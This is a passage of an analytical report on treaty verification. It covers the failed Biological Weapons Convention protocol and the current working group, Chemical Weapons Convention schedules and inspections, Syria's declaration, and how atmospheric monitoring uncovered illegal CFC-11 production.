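In September 1991 the parties appointed a group of government experts, called VEREX (for "verification experts"), to study whether compliance could be checked. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Some measures, such as satellite images and surveys of scientific publications, worked from a distance. Others, such as taking samples, auditing records or permanently stationing inspectors, required access to a site. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that combinations could give useful information about compliance.

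Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995 and moved slowly. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) proposed that each party send an initial declaration to a future organisation within 60 days of the protocol's entry into force. The reference to the organisation, the number 60 and even the word "verification" were still in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed.

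By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had put together a compromise text of about 200 pages. The text would have required parties to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random, asked about unclear declarations and investigated suspected violations at a party's request.

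The United States rejected the text in July 2001 and said further drafting could not fix it. Ambassador Donald Mahley gave three main reasons.

- The measures would not catch a determined cheat, who could work at an undeclared site or pass the work off as legitimate.
- Visits would put American biodefence secrets and companies' trade secrets at risk.
- The protocol could weaken national export controls on dual-use biological goods.

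The objection about secrets was serious, and critics found a further explanation for it in the Times report that September. The objection about cheats was only partly convincing. American negotiators were partly responsible for the protocol's weakness because they had pressed for fewer and less intrusive visits. The protocol would also have been some help against a programme like Biopreparat, much of which operated in large institutes and factories whose existence was not secret. Moscow would have had to declare some of these sites or explain why it had not. Visitors might still have missed the weapons work, but its managers would have had to stage a convincing civilian operation for them repeatedly.

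In December 2001 the United States proposed to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference suspended its work in disarray. The parties did not agree to discuss verification in a formal body again until 2022.

### The working group since 2022

The new attempt grew out of a 2021 proposal by US Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins for a working group. During the 2022 review conference, CBW Events reported that delegations were still divided over whether to negotiate new verification arrangements. The conference gave the group a broad mandate. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists its seven topics, which include scientific developments, transparency and international cooperation as well as compliance and verification.

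The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block the result. Its seventh session ended in December 2025 without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025), and the parties added more meetings. An eighth session in February 2026 made modest progress.

The support unit calculated that delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft by the end of the ninth session in August. The figure overstates how close they were to success, because under the group's procedure agreement on single paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails, and delegations had put off several of the hardest issues, including the role of consensus in any new bodies. At the opening meeting, some delegations refused to confirm in public what they had accepted in informal talks. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, told them to go home and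 "think about if they want to be serious".

Much of the disagreement is about trade. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences for biological equipment and materials, while exporting countries want to keep the final say over what might help a weapons programme. CBW Events calls this probably the most challenging issue. The group also disagrees about funding. The United States objected to wording that would let donors other than member states, such as the EU, pay into a cooperation fund. Iran and Russia have raised objections in several recent sessions.

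The draft report would set up another working group on verification, open to all parties. In August the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures. On the last day the Dutch facilitator offered a compromise on what the new group should discuss. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the compromise has three items that follow Article I: prohibited activities, agents and toxins with their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The meeting accepted them. After nearly four years, delegations had agreed on most of the agenda for another round of talks, which is a small result but more than they had managed in the two decades before 2022.

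By early December 2026 the working group had not adopted its report. UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* lists the next session for 7 to 11 December. The group's mandate then expires, and the next review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. He suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and could provide a basis for investigating alleged attacks.

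### Can anyone verify biology?

Sceptics argue that a weapons maker needs to keep very little. A few bacteria in a vial can become a large stock within days, and staff can sterilise the tank afterwards. Peaceful and hostile work also often look the same. Inspectors could therefore miss a weapons programme or suspect a harmless laboratory, and a clean report might give false reassurance.

Supporters reply that verification only has to make cheating risky and expensive, which is easier than proving that it never happens. An army that wants to use a biological weapon also has to produce the agent in bulk, fill munitions, test them and train people to use them, and each of these steps leaves traces.

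Iraq is the best evidence for this view. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply. This was far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents for weapons, and the defection of a senior official that August led it to admit filling bombs and missile warheads with them. But the inspectors needed four years to get these admissions, even with sweeping powers over a defeated country.

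Inspectors can probably uncover a large biological weapons programme if they have access that few governments would grant voluntarily, so the claim that biology cannot be verified is too strong. They are much less likely to find a small programme, and better biotechnology may allow small programmes to do more damage. At the August session, Meyer pointed to recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature.

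Some governments and researchers hope that data analysis can partly make up for the lack of inspections. In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but the US government has published few details. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review outlines a one-year voluntary pilot without site visits. Software would compare the annual reports with public information such as budgets, purchases and scientific papers. It might flag a sudden change in a laboratory's orders, or an active institute that stopped publishing. A human analyst would review each flag, and the government concerned could reply in writing before anyone called for formal consultations.

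The proposal's author admits that such a system would tend to flag open countries, because they publish the most data. If it could read only public reports, it would also miss the 74 restricted ones. Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, describing the idea as largely conceptual. They note that the convention has no body to judge a disputed flag, so the software could deepen disagreements. They see more promise in a more modest use, helping governments compile their own reports and spot inconsistencies between years. They also discuss tamper-evident digital records, which can show that nobody has altered a report since its submission but not whether the report was true.

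Software of this kind might have detected Iraq's orders of growth medium if the suppliers had handed over their sales records. It would have had much less useful evidence in the Soviet case, because Biopreparat could get most of what it needed from state factories, and its institutes published ordinary research as part of their cover.

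## Declarations and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) applies the general purpose criterion to chemicals. It entered into force in April 1997 and has 193 parties. Unlike the BWC, it has compulsory declarations and its own inspectors. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which checks compliance. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the number of inspectors at about 100.

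The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban covers every toxic chemical. The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1993) defines these as chemicals that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently harm people or animals through their action on life processes. That includes a good part of what the chemical industry makes, and 100 inspectors could not monitor it all. The drafters therefore made the checks narrower than the ban, concentrating them on three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and on factories whose equipment could make a listed chemical.

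### The schedules and their thresholds

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have served as weapons and have little or no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and industry needs Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. A fourth class covers plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic (carbon-based) chemicals.

| Class | Examples | Yearly amount that triggers declaration | Yearly amount that triggers inspection | Notice and maximum length of a routine visit |
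| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Any production, except under 100 g for research or medicine | Every declared facility | 24 hours; no limit |
| Schedule 2 | BZ, a disabling agent | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours; 96 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Amiton, a pesticide too toxic for farm use | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours; 96 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours; 96 hours |
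| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours; 24 hours |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Many pesticides and medicines | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes, in total or of one such chemical | 120 hours; 24 hours |

A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*, covers what a plant processed or consumed as well as what it made over the previous three years. It also forbids trade in these chemicals with states outside the convention, which gives a country with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation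 and Verification, Part VIII*, covers only production and requires rough ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

Chlorine falls outside all four classes. It is on no schedule and is not organic, so a factory that makes only chlorine never appears in a declaration. Using it as a weapon is as illegal as using sarin. But water companies everywhere need chlorine, so inspectors would learn almost nothing about anyone's intentions by counting the world's supply.

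### A routine visit

A factory in northern England that made 350 tonnes of a pesticide ingredient containing phosphorus last year would be over the limits for both declaration and inspection, even though the ingredient is not on any schedule. Compounds of this type have their own threshold because some pesticides are close chemical relatives of nerve agents.

Part IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires Britain to update its list of such sites within 90 days of the start of each year. The entry gives the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the number of plants there that make such chemicals, and a production range, in this case 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Part IX does not require the name of the chemical.

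OPCW software then picks sites at random, weighted by geography and by what the organisation knows about each site. A country's Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites together can receive at most three visits a year plus 5 per cent of the number of declared sites, or 20 visits, whichever is lower. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive up to eight visits a year, which gives the average site at most an 8 per cent chance of a visit. For a country with 1,000 sites, the limit is 20 visits and the average chance is at most 2 per cent.

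If the software selects the factory for inspection, the British authorities get at least five days' notice and telephone the company. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) describes what happens next.

1. Two to four inspectors land at a designated airport, where British officials check their written mandate, their UN passports and their sealed equipment.
2. At the factory, managers give a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors need it because the declaration tells them very little about how the site works.
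3. The team walks round the plant, control rooms, waste treatment and warehouses. It also typically asks to see the first-aid room, presumably because a stock of nerve-agent antidotes would be hard to explain.
4. The team compares the declaration with production logs, invoices and delivery notes for the previous year.

The inspectors check whether the declaration is accurate and, above all, whether the site is making a Schedule 1 chemical. Inspections only occasionally include sampling, and when they do, factory staff draw the sample while the inspectors watch.

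The company can protect its secrets through managed access, a set of rules that lets it shield unrelated information while inspectors check compliance. Staff may clear papers from desks, log off computers or cover equipment. They may also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet out of many and see only that one. The guide advises companies to use these methods sparingly, because covering everything looks suspicious.

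Within a day of finishing, the team writes a preliminary report, which the factory and the British officials can correct before both sides sign. Officials check that the inspectors have wiped their computers and are taking nothing away without permission. A final report, usually issued within two weeks, grades any discrepancy. A wrong address only requires a correction in the next declaration, while an undeclared plant requires a new declaration. The most serious grade, "uncertainty", means that missing records or blocked access prevented the team from ruling out a violation. It is very rare, and other governments take notice of it. In Britain the company could also face prosecution.

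This account comes from a government that wants inspections to go smoothly. A less willing host could use the five days to move drums and rinse out a reactor, but cleaning every seal and drain and forging consistent ledgers would be harder.

### The challenge inspection

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. To check undeclared sites, any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may request a challenge inspection under Article IX, which takes place at short notice. The suspected site may be anywhere on another party's territory or under that party's control. The request must explain the suspicion and the evidence for it.

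A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it. Within 12 hours of receiving the request, the council can reject it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Rejection requires three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision. The inspection therefore proceeds if at least 11 members vote against rejection, abstain or are absent, and no great power has a veto.

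The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X*, sets the deadlines.

| Time relative to the team's arrival in the country | What the deadline requires |
| --- | --- |
| At least 12 hours before | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after | The initial talks about the site's boundary end |
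| 36 hours after | The team is at the boundary (24 hours for a declared facility) |
| 108 hours after | The team is inside |

The inspection itself may last 84 hours. Although the notice is short, a host that uses every hour it is allowed can keep inspectors out of the buildings for 120 hours after the warning, the same notice that the pesticide factory gets. For most of this time, however, inspectors are at the boundary, taking air and soil samples and checking lorries as they leave.

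Managed access applies here too, and the host may take measures to protect national security. If it refuses full access to a room, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way, for example by letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The convention does not let a host refuse the whole inspection, but the 1998 American law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse one that might threaten national security.

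### Why nobody has requested one

No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the British guide, whose text dates from 2023 or later, though Britain and others have held practice inspections. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame great-power protection. A state with a powerful patron, such as Syria with Russia, is risky to accuse, and governments doubt that an accusation would lead to anything. This is plausible, but the patron can use its Security Council veto to block only the response, not the inspection. The explanation also fits the American accusations against Iran less well, since Washington was willing to make them in public.

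A state that accuses another also takes a risk. It has to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can say that the inspectors cleared it. The accused state can then request an inspection of the accuser's own military sites. Governments may therefore prefer not to request an inspection even when they suspect a violation.

States parties also have less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. A party can ask for an explanation through the Executive Council, and the state questioned must answer within 10 days. After an alleged attack, the OPCW can send investigators under several procedures, and International Peace Institute (2017) notes that they can leave within 24 hours. In Syria, a challenge inspection would have added little legal authority, because a 2013 decision already entitled inspectors to visit any suspected site. That seems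 the best explanation for why no party requested one there, while the risk to the accuser better explains the other cases.

The most flattering explanation is that the threat of an inspection has kept everyone honest. Syria rules that out as a general account.

### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW soon found inconsistencies in the declaration. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* (2026) reports that the OPCW listed 26 problems, of which seven had been resolved by September 2026.

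The right of access did not help much in Syria. The United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told 'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist* reports that talks between the inspectors and the Syrian authorities lapsed for more than two and a half years before resuming in late 2023. At that briefing, Britain insisted that the inspectors were entitled to visit every site in Syria, while Russia said that Syria had fully met its obligations. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights as a member in 2021, and separately investigated who had carried out the chemical attacks.

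After President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, Syria's new government let the inspectors in. Besides the 26 sites Syria had declared, the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. UN Geneva (2026) reported that in May 2026 a team found a large cache of undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Syria put the number of bombs and rockets at more than 70.

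In June Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage sites and the hidden munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria regained its rights in July. In August the OPCW watched the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first such destruction in the country since 2014. In early November a team identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

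The OPCW may never close its file on Syria's chemical weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, did not expect a completely accurate declaration. Officials of the old government hid or destroyed many of the records, and mines make some sites dangerous to visit.

The inspectors compared samples, documents and quantities, and did well at detecting that something was missing. For 12 years they refused to certify the result, but they could not find the weapons without a government willing to help.

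### Thin coverage, short careers and tear gas

In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 inspections at industrial sites, reaching about one in twenty of the nearly 5,000 sites liable to inspection. Inspectors visit riskier sites more often. In Britain, they visit a Schedule 1 facility every two or three years and a Schedule 2 site every three or four, but the interval for the other classes cannot be predicted, according to the British guide. Most of the 5,000 sites make only unscheduled chemicals, so many will probably go decades between inspections. A new or unlisted agent could also most easily go unnoticed at these plants, because their equipment is often the most adaptable.

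Hiring more inspectors would not fix this by itself, because the treaty caps the number of visits per country. The OPCW also has trouble keeping staff, who may normally serve for only seven years. The limit is meant to prevent a permanent bureaucracy and to share out the posts, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that it causes a brain drain. An inspector who joined in 2014 to work on Syria's declaration would have reached the limit in 2021, with most of the questions still open.

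The law-enforcement exemption is a weakness in the ban itself. The convention lets governments use toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including domestic riot control, but forbids the use of riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare. The text does not say which other chemicals the police may use. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, which killed more than 120 hostages. A state could develop a military weapon while claiming it was for law enforcement. In December 2021 the parties decided, over Russia's opposition, that law enforcement does not cover aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

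Tear gas remains a problem because each party must name the riot control agents it holds but not how much it has, so inspectors have no total to check. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, delivered in October 2026, accused Russia of systematically using such agents in Ukraine, which Russia denies.

### Adding the novichoks

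Changing the main text of the convention requires an amendment conference at which no party votes against the change, followed by ratification. The schedules have an easier procedure because they are in an annex. A party proposes a change, the OPCW's director-general has 60 days to evaluate it, and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council approves and no party objects within a further 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it. The process takes about 14 months if every deadline is used in full. A single objection sends the proposal to the annual conference of all parties.

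The parties first changed the schedules in 2019, as the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes. They added novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. A Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992 and published chemical structures in 2008, but no government formally proposed listing novichoks before March 2018, when somebody used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility.

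The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two additions to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and the council backed them in January 2019. Russia objected and proposed its own additions. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the four new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack.

The general purpose criterion made Novichoks illegal as weapons even before they were listed. Listing them also required states to declare them and open the facilities to inspectors. The listing took twenty months, which is reasonably quick for a treaty with 193 parties, especially as the accused state had to agree. Before that, governments had known about the agents for a quarter of a century but left them unlisted to avoid drawing attention to how they were made. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that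 the 1997 inspection rules still largely work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed.

### What depends on chemistry

Several parts of the system work only because chemicals are physical substances. A laboratory can identify sarin, or the products it breaks down into, by comparing a sample with known chemical signatures. Two competent laboratories should get the same answer, regardless of their governments' views. Under managed access, a host may also limit the analysis to checking whether scheduled chemicals are present, so the inspectors learn nothing about the recipe of a commercial product.

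Inspectors can also check quantities by adding up what a plant bought, made, sold and threw away, and asking about any difference. An army needs chemical agents by the tonne, so it makes sense to set thresholds in tonnes and watch for lorries at the gate. Challenge inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving a site. This restriction hardly matters for a stockpile of nerve gas, but it would matter a great deal for anything that fits on a hard disk.

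The rest of the system depends little on chemistry. Yearly declarations, random selection, escorts, covered equipment, graded findings and a council that needs 31 votes to stop an inspection would work for any technology housed in known buildings whose owners are accountable for them.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast chemical verification, which checks whether a substance is present, with AI verification, which must judge whether a capability is dangerous. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, since the OPCW already inspects pesticide factories because of what their equipment could make. But inspectors there still look for Schedule 1 chemicals, and they can determine by sampling whether any are present.

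## Detecting violations from a distance under the ozone and nuclear test treaties

Chemical weapons inspectors have to enter a factory to take samples, but some other banned activities leave evidence that outsiders can collect from another country. A banned gas mixes into the atmosphere, an underground nuclear explosion shakes rock on other continents, and a large AI training run may show up in electricity demand. Remote monitoring measures such changes in the shared environment and traces them to a source. It has detected at least one large violation, of the ban on the gas CFC-11.

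### A ban on making a gas

The 1987 Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, carry chlorine up to that layer, where it destroys ozone.

The Protocol limits how much of each listed substance a country may produce and consume. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a government can work it out from factory and customs records. Unlike ENMOD, the Protocol does not require proof of damage. But governments report their own figures, and the Protocol has no international inspectors to check them.

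The ban on producing CFCs became worldwide in 2010, but emissions continued because old foam in buildings and refrigerators slowly leaks CFC-11. This foam still held about 1.4 million tonnes of the gas in 2008. Some CFC-11 would therefore keep reaching the air even if every country obeyed the ban, and gas from a secret factory would mix with these lawful leaks.

### A slower decline

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported three signs of new CFC-11 emissions. The team, based mainly at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), measured air from 12 remote sites around the world. Staff at the sites filled pairs of flasks about once a week and sent them to a laboratory in Colorado, and automatic instruments at six of the sites took readings several times a day.

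- From 2002 to 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell by 0.85 per cent a year. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it fell by only 0.4 per cent a year.
- The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by half. Air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so a bigger difference points to new emissions in the north.
- At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn readings of CFC-11 began after 2012 to rise and fall together with industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Those other gases had already moved together every autumn since 2009, which makes a change in the winds an unlikely explanation.

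The team estimated that emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, although countries had reported production close to zero since 2006. The estimated increase of 13,000 tonnes a year has a standard deviation of 5,000, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true increase was between 8,000 and 18,000 tonnes a year.

Changes in air circulation could have caused part of this, because sunlight destroys CFC-11 in the stratosphere and the gas lasts longer when less air circulates up there. The team tested this with climate models and found that the real increase might be as little as half the estimate. But whenever they held emissions constant in the models, the difference between the hemispheres did not grow as it had in reality.

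Old foam was also a poor explanation, because its leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. Demolition of old buildings should have raised emissions first in the rich countries that had used most of the gas in the 1970s, but American emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

### The calculation with one box

A simplified version of the calculation treats the whole atmosphere as one well-mixed box. Suppose the box holds a stock B of CFC-11, E is the amount emitted each year, and τ is the lifetime, meaning the average number of years the gas survives. Then:

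change in stock per year = E − B/τ

If the stock shrinks by a fraction d each year, the equation becomes:

E = B × (1/τ − d)

The gas has a lifetime of 57.5 years, so the atmosphere destroys 1/57.5, or about 1.74 per cent, of the stock each year. If all emissions stopped, the stock would shrink at that rate. It shrank by only 0.85 per cent a year before 2012, so emissions must have been replacing the other 0.89 per cent. Associated Press (2018) gave the rounder figures of 2 per cent a year and a lifetime of about 50 years.

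The table uses rounded stocks calculated from the measured concentrations.

| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock in the atmosphere | 6.0 million tonnes | 5.6 million tonnes | |
| Yearly decline | 0.85% | 0.4% | |
| Emissions if the lifetime is 57.5 years | 53,000 tonnes | 75,000 tonnes | 22,000 tonnes |
| Emissions if the lifetime is 52 years | 64,000 tonnes | 85,000 tonnes | 21,000 tonnes |

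The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling in both periods, so the violation shows up only in the rate of decline. Scientists are unsure how long CFC-11 lasts in the atmosphere, but assuming a shorter lifetime raises the emission estimates for both periods by about 10,000 tonnes and hardly changes the difference between them.

The one-box answer is higher than the published 13,000 tonnes. The published figure averages 2014 to 2016, when the decline was probably a little faster. It also comes from a three-box model, with one box for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere.

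The method needs very precise measurements. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly decline changes the later emissions figure by 5,600 tonnes, so the method would have missed a factory that leaked a few hundred tonnes a year.

The estimated size of the violation also depends on the baseline used. Emissions from old foam should have been falling after 2010, and later estimates that allow for this put the excess at 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018.

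### From a hemisphere to two provinces

A single-box model cannot show where the gas came from, because the gas has mixed with air from elsewhere by the time it reaches a remote station. Matt Rigby, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Bristol, told Eos that "the further you get from the source, the more diffuse the signal becomes."

Rigby and colleagues therefore turned in 2019 to stations closer to industry, as they describe in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*. Most of these stations were in Europe and North America, and their readings fitted a gradual decline. But stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded short spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over, and the spikes had grown since 2013.

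The researchers then used weather data to simulate how the wind carries pollution, and worked out which pattern of emissions would best reproduce the spikes. They estimated that emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The increase in eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

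Wind models can trace emissions to a province but not to a factory, and they cannot show whether officials knew. In 2018 the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam makers were still using CFC-11. The reporters and campaigners could find the users but not judge their total emissions, which scientists could estimate from atmospheric measurements.

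Finding the main source also depended partly on luck. Rigby and colleagues say they could not have located it if it had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China. They also could not have located it in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa, where there were too few stations.

### The fall in emissions

Global CFC-11 emissions soon fell, by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the rise. Emissions in eastern China were 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 levels stopped varying together with those of the other industrial gases.

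China had begun inspections in late 2018 and closed some illegal plants, although the inspectors found only small amounts of production compared with what atmospheric measurements implied. Some of the decline in production may have come before the NOAA team published its findings in May 2018. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, had fallen in eastern China one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 did, so production was probably declining in 2017 and 2018. Publicity may still have helped, since the team had presented the anomaly at conferences in 2016.

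Nobody knows how much CFC-11 the hidden factories made, because foam traps much of the gas and air measurements detect only what escapes. Estimates for 2013–2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, and the trapped gas will leak for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) says that it is impossible to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped, given the gaps in the monitoring network and the uncertainty about leaks from old products.

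For another gas, HFC-23, detection has not led quickly to an agreed source. HFC-23 is mainly a by-product of making a refrigerant, and the same assessment put global emissions at up to eight times what scientists expected. The gap between measured and reported emissions was one of the more contentious subjects at the parties' November 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that covers the talks. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reported that the discrepancy was still a concern at the next meeting, a year later. New regional stations are the right remedy, and the parties have been looking for sites, but the process is slow.

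### How the Protocol changes and keeps its members

The original Protocol required richer countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

They could move so fast because the Protocol allows "adjustments", which tighten the limits on substances already listed. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. As of July 2026, the parties had never voted on anything under the Protocol, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The possibility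 of a vote may still make consensus easier to reach.

Adding a new group of substances requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier refrigerants. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they strongly warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment had 173 ratifications by July 2026, while each of the older amendments had 197.

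Three standing expert panels report to the parties at least every four years on the science of ozone depletion, its environmental effects, and the relevant technology and economics. When the parties negotiate new limits, they therefore have recent advice on which chemicals are damaging the ozone layer and what could replace them.

The Protocol also bars parties from trading controlled substances with non-parties, unless the parties accept that a non-party is obeying the limits anyway. A country that refused to join would have lost most of its suppliers if it imported CFCs, or most of its customers if it produced them. The Protocol now has 198 parties, including every state that could join.

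The ozone treaty also rewarded poorer countries with extra years before their limits began and with a Multilateral Fund that pays the additional costs of complying. The fund received a record 965 million dollars for 2024–2026. The technology panel estimated that it would need between 1.28 and 1.76 billion for 2027–2029, but VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the parties settled on 695 million in November. At the July talks, the United States and Australia had argued that the last round provided far more than countries needed. The 28 per cent cut may do little harm if they are right, but otherwise the countries now starting to reduce HFCs will have less reason to hurry.

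When a country misses its limits, an Implementation Committee of ten parties examines the case and recommends a response to the full meeting of the parties. The procedure was designed mainly to bring countries back into compliance, so it usually begins with a plan and help to carry it out. The parties first suspended a member's trading rights in November 2025, when they barred trade with North Korea in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a group of transitional refrigerants. At the same meeting they failed to agree on the committee's membership, which they settled at an extraordinary session the following July.

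### Did the ozone treaty succeed only because substitutes existed?

Sceptics say, with good reason, that the Montreal Protocol was easy because industry had substitutes to sell. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to profit from the replacements.

But most of the replacements were not ready in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for them around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked likely. According to the World Meteorological Organization's assessment, the controls "stimulated" the development of substitutes. The New Indian Express opinion article *Climate action whose time is here* (2026) similarly argues that binding schedules gave companies the confidence to invest. The article advocates extending the Protocol, but DuPont's history supports this point.

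The objection is stronger where substitutes are still missing. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas that destroys ozone, and delegates were still discussing it in July 2026. The Protocol also exempts substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, a process that should destroy them. A study described in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* projects that 3.6 per cent of these substances will escape, instead of the 0.5 per cent that experts had assumed. This could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

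The CFC-11 case shows that substitutes were not enough either. Foam makers had alternatives in 2013, but some apparently went back to the banned gas. One suggested reason is that the Protocol's own limits were making the first generation of substitutes scarce, and these companies did not want to switch to the next. The objection is therefore about half right. The prospect of substitutes made the treaty easier to accept, but the treaty also sped up their arrival, and someone still had to monitor the atmosphere afterwards.

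### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, underground nuclear tests were harder to identify from a distance than to detect. Seismometers could pick up many of the explosions from far away but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor.

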